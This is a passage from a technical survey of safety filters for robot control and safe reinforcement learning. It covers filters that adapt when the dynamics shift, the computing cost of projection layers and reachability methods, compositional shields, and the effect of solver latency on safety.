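A margin based on disagreement between networks can fail if the world changes after training. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a filter for a simulated car and then added a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. The same increase in speed would raise the stopping distance of the car in the running example from 10 m to 22.5 m. The networks had learned from similar data without a slippery zone, so they still agreed when they were all wrong. The filter of Seo and colleagues did not react, and the car crashed. CAPSULE's margin would probably not have widened either, because it also depends on what networks learned before the change.

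*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the filter's threshold during use, based on errors in its own safety predictions. In the paper's simulations, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. But the method checks one learned estimate against another. Cao and Bansal found that its error signal stayed at zero for several steps in the slippery zone, because both estimates came from the same wrong model.

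Cao and Bansal instead compare the predicted state with the state reported by the sensors. Their filter draws a region around each new prediction, based on recent errors, and judges an action by the worst state in that region. They aim for the real state to fall outside the region in 20 per cent of steps. Whenever it does, the filter lowers a tuning parameter by 0.04, which tends to widen the region. Otherwise, it raises the parameter by 0.01. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

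Their theorem limits how often the real state falls outside the region, not how often the robot fails. The limit is also weak over short periods. With their simulation settings, it allows the state to be outside the region in up to 47 per cent of the first 100 steps. The filter can react only after it has observed an error, and Cao and Bansal state that it provides no formal safety guarantee.

They also tested it on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, in 480 runs split among four filters. The runs replayed recorded throws under normal conditions, with a sudden jerk, or with camera images delayed by ten steps (about two thirds of a second). With delayed images, the new filter rescued about twice as many failing throws as the best alternative. Seo and colleagues' filter also rescued many throws after a sudden jerk. Because the actions were prerecorded, the test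 did not show how a task policy would respond to the corrections. In simulation, where a policy did respond, the new filter reduced failures but left more tasks unfinished, because the policy had not learned to resume after an intervention.

A filter can also update its model of the dynamics instead of only widening its margin. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do this for changes in properties such as friction or gravity that the agent cannot observe directly. They train a set of basic prediction functions in advance and combine them during use:

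$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The functions g_i stay fixed, and the weights b_i come from a quick least-squares fit to recent transitions. Suppose one function describes a car that brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry road and another describes a car that brakes at 1 m/s² on ice. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², the fit gives each function a weight of one half, and the predicted stopping distance from 10 m/s rises from the dry-road value of 10 m to 16.7 m. The reward policy also receives the weights, so it too can adapt without retraining. The shield then adds a margin based on recent prediction errors.

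In simulated Safety Gymnasium tasks, the method balanced reward and safety better than the alternatives, including under conditions absent from training. In theory, its average violation rate depends on the prediction error, so a poor fit weakens the protection. The method also needs some transitions under the new conditions to fit its weights, so a car that drives onto ice still relies on the dry-road weights for its first few steps.

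## What the correction costs to compute

The heavy computation for a correction can happen before training, in every training update, or each time the agent acts. Oh and colleagues describe how reachability-based safety filters compute a safe set in advance, while predictive and barrier filters do much of their computation at each control step. The table extends the comparison to the other designs. The computation in the "each action" column also happens during training, because the agent acts while it learns.

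| Design | Before training | At each training update | At each action | What the main cost depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form safety layer | Fit a small sensitivity model | Almost nothing | One small network pass and a few vector products | Signals × action components |
| Projection in the environment | Find a valid barrier or safe set | Nothing | One quadratic program | Size of the program × solver iterations |
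| Projection inside the policy | The same | Projections and derivatives for a whole batch | One quadratic program | Batch size × cost of one projection |
| Filter with an exact safe set | Compute a value for every grid point | Nothing | A table lookup | Points per dimension, to the power of the number of dimensions |
| Shield | Solve a game on the abstract model | Nothing | A table lookup | States × actions |
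| Rollout check | Find or train a fallback policy | Nothing | A simulation of the fallback | Horizon × cost of one model step |
| Learned editor | Nothing | Train a second policy and a cost critic | One extra network pass | Size of the networks |
| Trust-region projection | Nothing | Solve two systems of equations in the curvature matrix | Nothing | Number of weights × solver iterations |

With five signals and ten action components, Dalal and colleagues' formula needs little more than 100 multiplications. An editor with two hidden layers of 256 units needs at least 65,000, which still takes well under a millisecond. A rollout check can take much more computation. If the monitor uses the training simulator and looks 100 steps ahead, checking an action can take 100 times as much simulation as carrying it out.

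Trust-region projection adds no computation after training. During training, the matrix H has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with 10,000 weights gives it 100 million entries. These algorithms usually avoid building H and solve the equations by repeatedly multiplying vectors by it, where each product takes about as much computation as one or two gradients. PCPO with KL projection solves two such systems per update, one for the reward gradient and one for the constraint gradient, while plain TRPO solves only the first.

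### Differentiating through the projection

A general quadratic program has no short formula for its solution, so a solver approaches the answer in steps. According to *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (Zhao, Zaretskiy and colleagues, 2026), most of the computation in interior-point methods, a common family of solvers, goes into one matrix factorisation per step. If the matrix is dense, doubling its number of rows and columns means each factorisation takes about eight times as much computation.

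A policy with the projection inside it also needs the derivative of the solution. Unrolling all the solver's steps would be slow. Song, Schwan and colleagues (2026), in *CuPIQP*, instead differentiate the optimality conditions, the equations F(p, x) = 0 that link the program's inputs p to its solution x:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial p}=-\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial p}$$

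This takes one more system of linear equations, however many steps the solver needed. For a projection onto linear limits, it gives the Jacobian from the section on learning:

$$M=I-G^\top(GG^\top)^{-1}G$$

The rows of G are the sensitivities of the active constraints. The projection formula already uses the inverse of GGᵀ, so M takes little extra computation.

Even so, Markgraf and colleagues found that training took longer with the projection inside the policy than with it in the environment. Over 10,000 training steps of TD3 on the same type of processor, it took 3.6 times as long for navigation, 6.0 times for the pendulum, 12.0 times for the quadrotor and 12.3 times for the building. After training, both placements require solving one projection per action, so only training is slower.

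They attribute the extra time to computing the derivatives with a general-purpose library, CVXPYLayers, and the growing gap to the constraints. In navigation, the filter only has to place one point, the action, inside a given safe action set. In the other tasks, it has to fit a whole set inside another set, because disturbances can lead from one action to many next states. The quadrotor and the building also have more state variables and action components than the pendulum.

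The number of projections probably matters as well. If the projection is in the environment, the agent needs one per step. If it is inside the policy, TD3 also has to project the policy's actions for every state in a training batch. For a batch of 256 states, each critic update needs 256 projected actions, and each policy update, which TD3 usually makes after every second critic update, needs another 256 with derivatives. That averages 384 extra projections per step. Song and colleagues' timings are consistent with this explanation. When they trained a predictive controller for a simulated quadrotor by differentiating through its quadratic programs, solving the programs took 60 to 94 per cent of the time, while the backward passes took only about 5 to 6 per cent with their own solver.

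### Faster projection layers

Markgraf and colleagues expect newer software to narrow the gap. *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program* (2025) notes that CVXPYLayers computes derivatives only on the CPU, so a network that trains on a GPU has to send data back and forth. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) avoids this transfer and also exploits the structure of projection problems.

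Pinet splits the constraints into two groups, such as equations and simple bounds, so that projecting onto either group takes only a formula. It then alternates between them for a fixed number of rounds. Unlike the one-at-a-time corrections in the earlier examples, it carries a running correction from round to round and converges to the nearest point that satisfies both groups. Grontas and colleagues compared it with CVXPYLayers on problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities:

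| Task | CVXPYLayers | Pinet on a CPU | Pinet on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train for 25 passes through the data | about 10 minutes | 28 s | 4 s |
| Solve one problem | 12.0 ms | 5.2 ms | 6.5 ms |
| Solve 1,024 problems | 2,592 ms | 96 ms | 14 ms |

The solutions were about equally good. Pinet was about twice as fast on a single problem, but on a batch it was 27 times as fast with a CPU and about 190 times as fast with a GPU. It therefore helps mainly with training. A deployed filter corrects one action at a time, so a conventional solver may be faster. On single convex problems of the same size, the solver OSQP took 0.6 ms when it could reuse its set-up, while Pinet took 5.5 ms.

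If projections accounted for all the extra time in the building task and became 27 times as fast, the ratio of 12.3 would fall to about 1.4. This estimate is optimistic because Grontas and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning and the speed-up depends on the size of the problem. Zhao and colleagues' GPU layer was 17 to 30 times as fast as CVXPYLayers on portfolios of 1,000 assets and 101 to 137 times as fast on those of 5,000, but a robot's action has far fewer components.

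Pinet also requires convex constraints. It satisfies equality constraints exactly but inequality constraints only approximately, because it stops after a fixed number of iterations. A safety filter built on it would need a small margin on the inequalities.

Song and colleagues' solver handles up to 16,384 programs at once. In their quadrotor experiment, training was 4.6 and 7.8 times as fast with it as with two other GPU solvers. All five solvers tested reduced the position error from 187 to 55 mm, so the faster software saved time without changing what the controller learned. With small batches, an eight-core CPU was faster than the GPU.

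### Computing a safe set in advance

With an exact safe set, the correction takes little computation at run time, but someone has to compute the set first. The standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, divides the state space into a grid and calculates a safety value at every point. The car's state is a distance and a speed, so a grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points. With six state variables it has 100⁶ = 10¹² points, and storing their values takes 8 terabytes at eight bytes each.

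The calculation also has to compare actions at every point. If the actions are on a grid too, this adds a second exponential factor. With three action components and ten values for each, one pass over the six-dimensional grid needs 10¹⁵ evaluations, and the method makes many passes.

Exact reachability is practical only up to about five or six dimensions. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the limit at about five, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) gives much the same figure. With 100 grid points per dimension, each added dimension needs a hundred times more memory, so better hardware helps little. A humanoid with 29 joints has at least 58 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid would have at least 10¹¹⁶ points.

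When a system consists of parts that don't affect each other, Chen and Tomlin reconstruct the exact solution from smaller ones. Six variables in three independent pairs then need three grids of 10,000 points instead of one grid of 10¹² points. The joints of a robot arm affect each other, so this shortcut does not apply to them.

The alternative is to approximate the solution. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) replaces the large table with classifiers, whose number at each time step does not grow with the number of state variables. DeepReach, a later method, trains a neural network to approximate the safety value. These methods can handle more state variables but lose the guarantee of an exact solution, so engineers need to check a learned safe set separately before relying on it.

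### Shields and hidden states

The computation needed for a shield grows in the same way, because each new feature multiplies the number of states in the model. The water tank game has 602 states. If a second tank shared a safety rule with the first, the combined game would have 602², or about 362,000.

Computing a shield takes more work if the agent can't observe its exact state, because the shield then has to account for sets of states in which the agent might be. A model with three states has seven such sets, and one with 101 states has about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Software need not list them all, but the problem is hard in the worst case. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the work by dividing the model into parts and computing a local shield for each. The agent may take an action only if every local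 shield permits that action for the states the shield covers.

Suppose the model is a grid divided into quadrants. Each local model contains its own quadrant and the neighbouring cells that the agent could enter next. The local problem ends at those cells, so solving it does not establish whether the agent can stay safe beyond them. Carr and colleagues therefore add the possible entry points to the starting states of the next quadrant's shield. Together, the local models must cover every state.

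They compared the time needed for one overall shield with the time for a set of local ones. In *Obstacle*, an agent crosses a grid with hidden traps, and in *Intercept*, it has to catch a robot before the robot escapes:

| Task | States | One shield | Local shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Obstacle*, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| *Obstacle*, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| *Obstacle*, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
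| *Obstacle*, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| *Intercept*, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

Dividing the model did not help on the smallest grid but helped a lot on the bigger ones. Carr and colleagues report that their agents stayed safe in environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle. Their synthesis times show a smaller increase in size. Among models of known size, the largest that local shields could handle had between 1.6 and 5 times as many states as the largest that a single shield could handle.

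### When the answer arrives late

Computation time also affects safety, because the machine keeps moving while the filter calculates. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 10 m from the wall, where only full braking is safe. If the filter takes one control step of 0.1 s to respond and the car coasts meanwhile, the car starts braking 9 m from the wall and hits it at about 3 m/s, even though the filter computed the right action.

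*Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most analyses of barrier filters assume the solver returns a solution instantly. A designer can allow for a known delay by starting the correction earlier. With a delay of 0.1 s, the car needs 11 m instead of 10 m at this speed. A slow filter therefore has to be more conservative, which can reduce reward.

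The designer has to plan for the solver's slowest run rather than its typical one. In Grontas and colleagues' tests on convex problems with 1,000 variables, the solver OSQP usually took about 60 ms, but its slowest run took 950 ms. A controller that needs an answer every 100 ms would usually get it in time, but in the slowest case the answer would arrive more than eight steps late. Mestres and colleagues add that in aerospace, engineers would have to certify the solver for every flight scenario, which can be difficult.

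Simple constraints allow a firm bound on computing time. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) covers one linear safety constraint with lower and upper limits on each action component. In one case, its algorithm finds the exact answer in at most as many passes as there are components. It fixes any component that reaches its limit and adjusts the others to make up the difference. In the worked example of the safety layer, the corrected action was (0.4, 0.2). If the first component cannot go below 0.5, it is fixed at 0.5 and the second falls to 0, which again brings the predicted reading to its limit of 1.5. If the second also cannot go below 0.1, no safe action exists. The paper gives an exact test for this, whereas a general solver that stops without an answer may not show whether the problem has no solution or the solver failed.

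Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) met a much tighter deadline on a real electric motor in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*. Their controller had 150 microseconds for each step, and their quadratic program never took more than 28 microseconds. Pinet's 5 ms for a single problem is more than 30 times that limit, although its test problems were probably much larger. For even tighter deadlines, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues offer a learned approximation of the filter, but the safety guarantee covers only the exact version.

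A filter can also run its solver less often. Ogri and colleagues monitor how quickly the safety margin is shrinking and how much the current action differs from the one the controller would now choose. They start a new calculation only when either measure reaches a threshold, which they set so that enough margin remains until the new action takes effect. In a simulation of a spacecraft's approach, this kept the spacecraft safe with fewer solver calls than a filter that ran at fixed intervals and allowed for the same delay. The safety guarantee applies only to linear systems.
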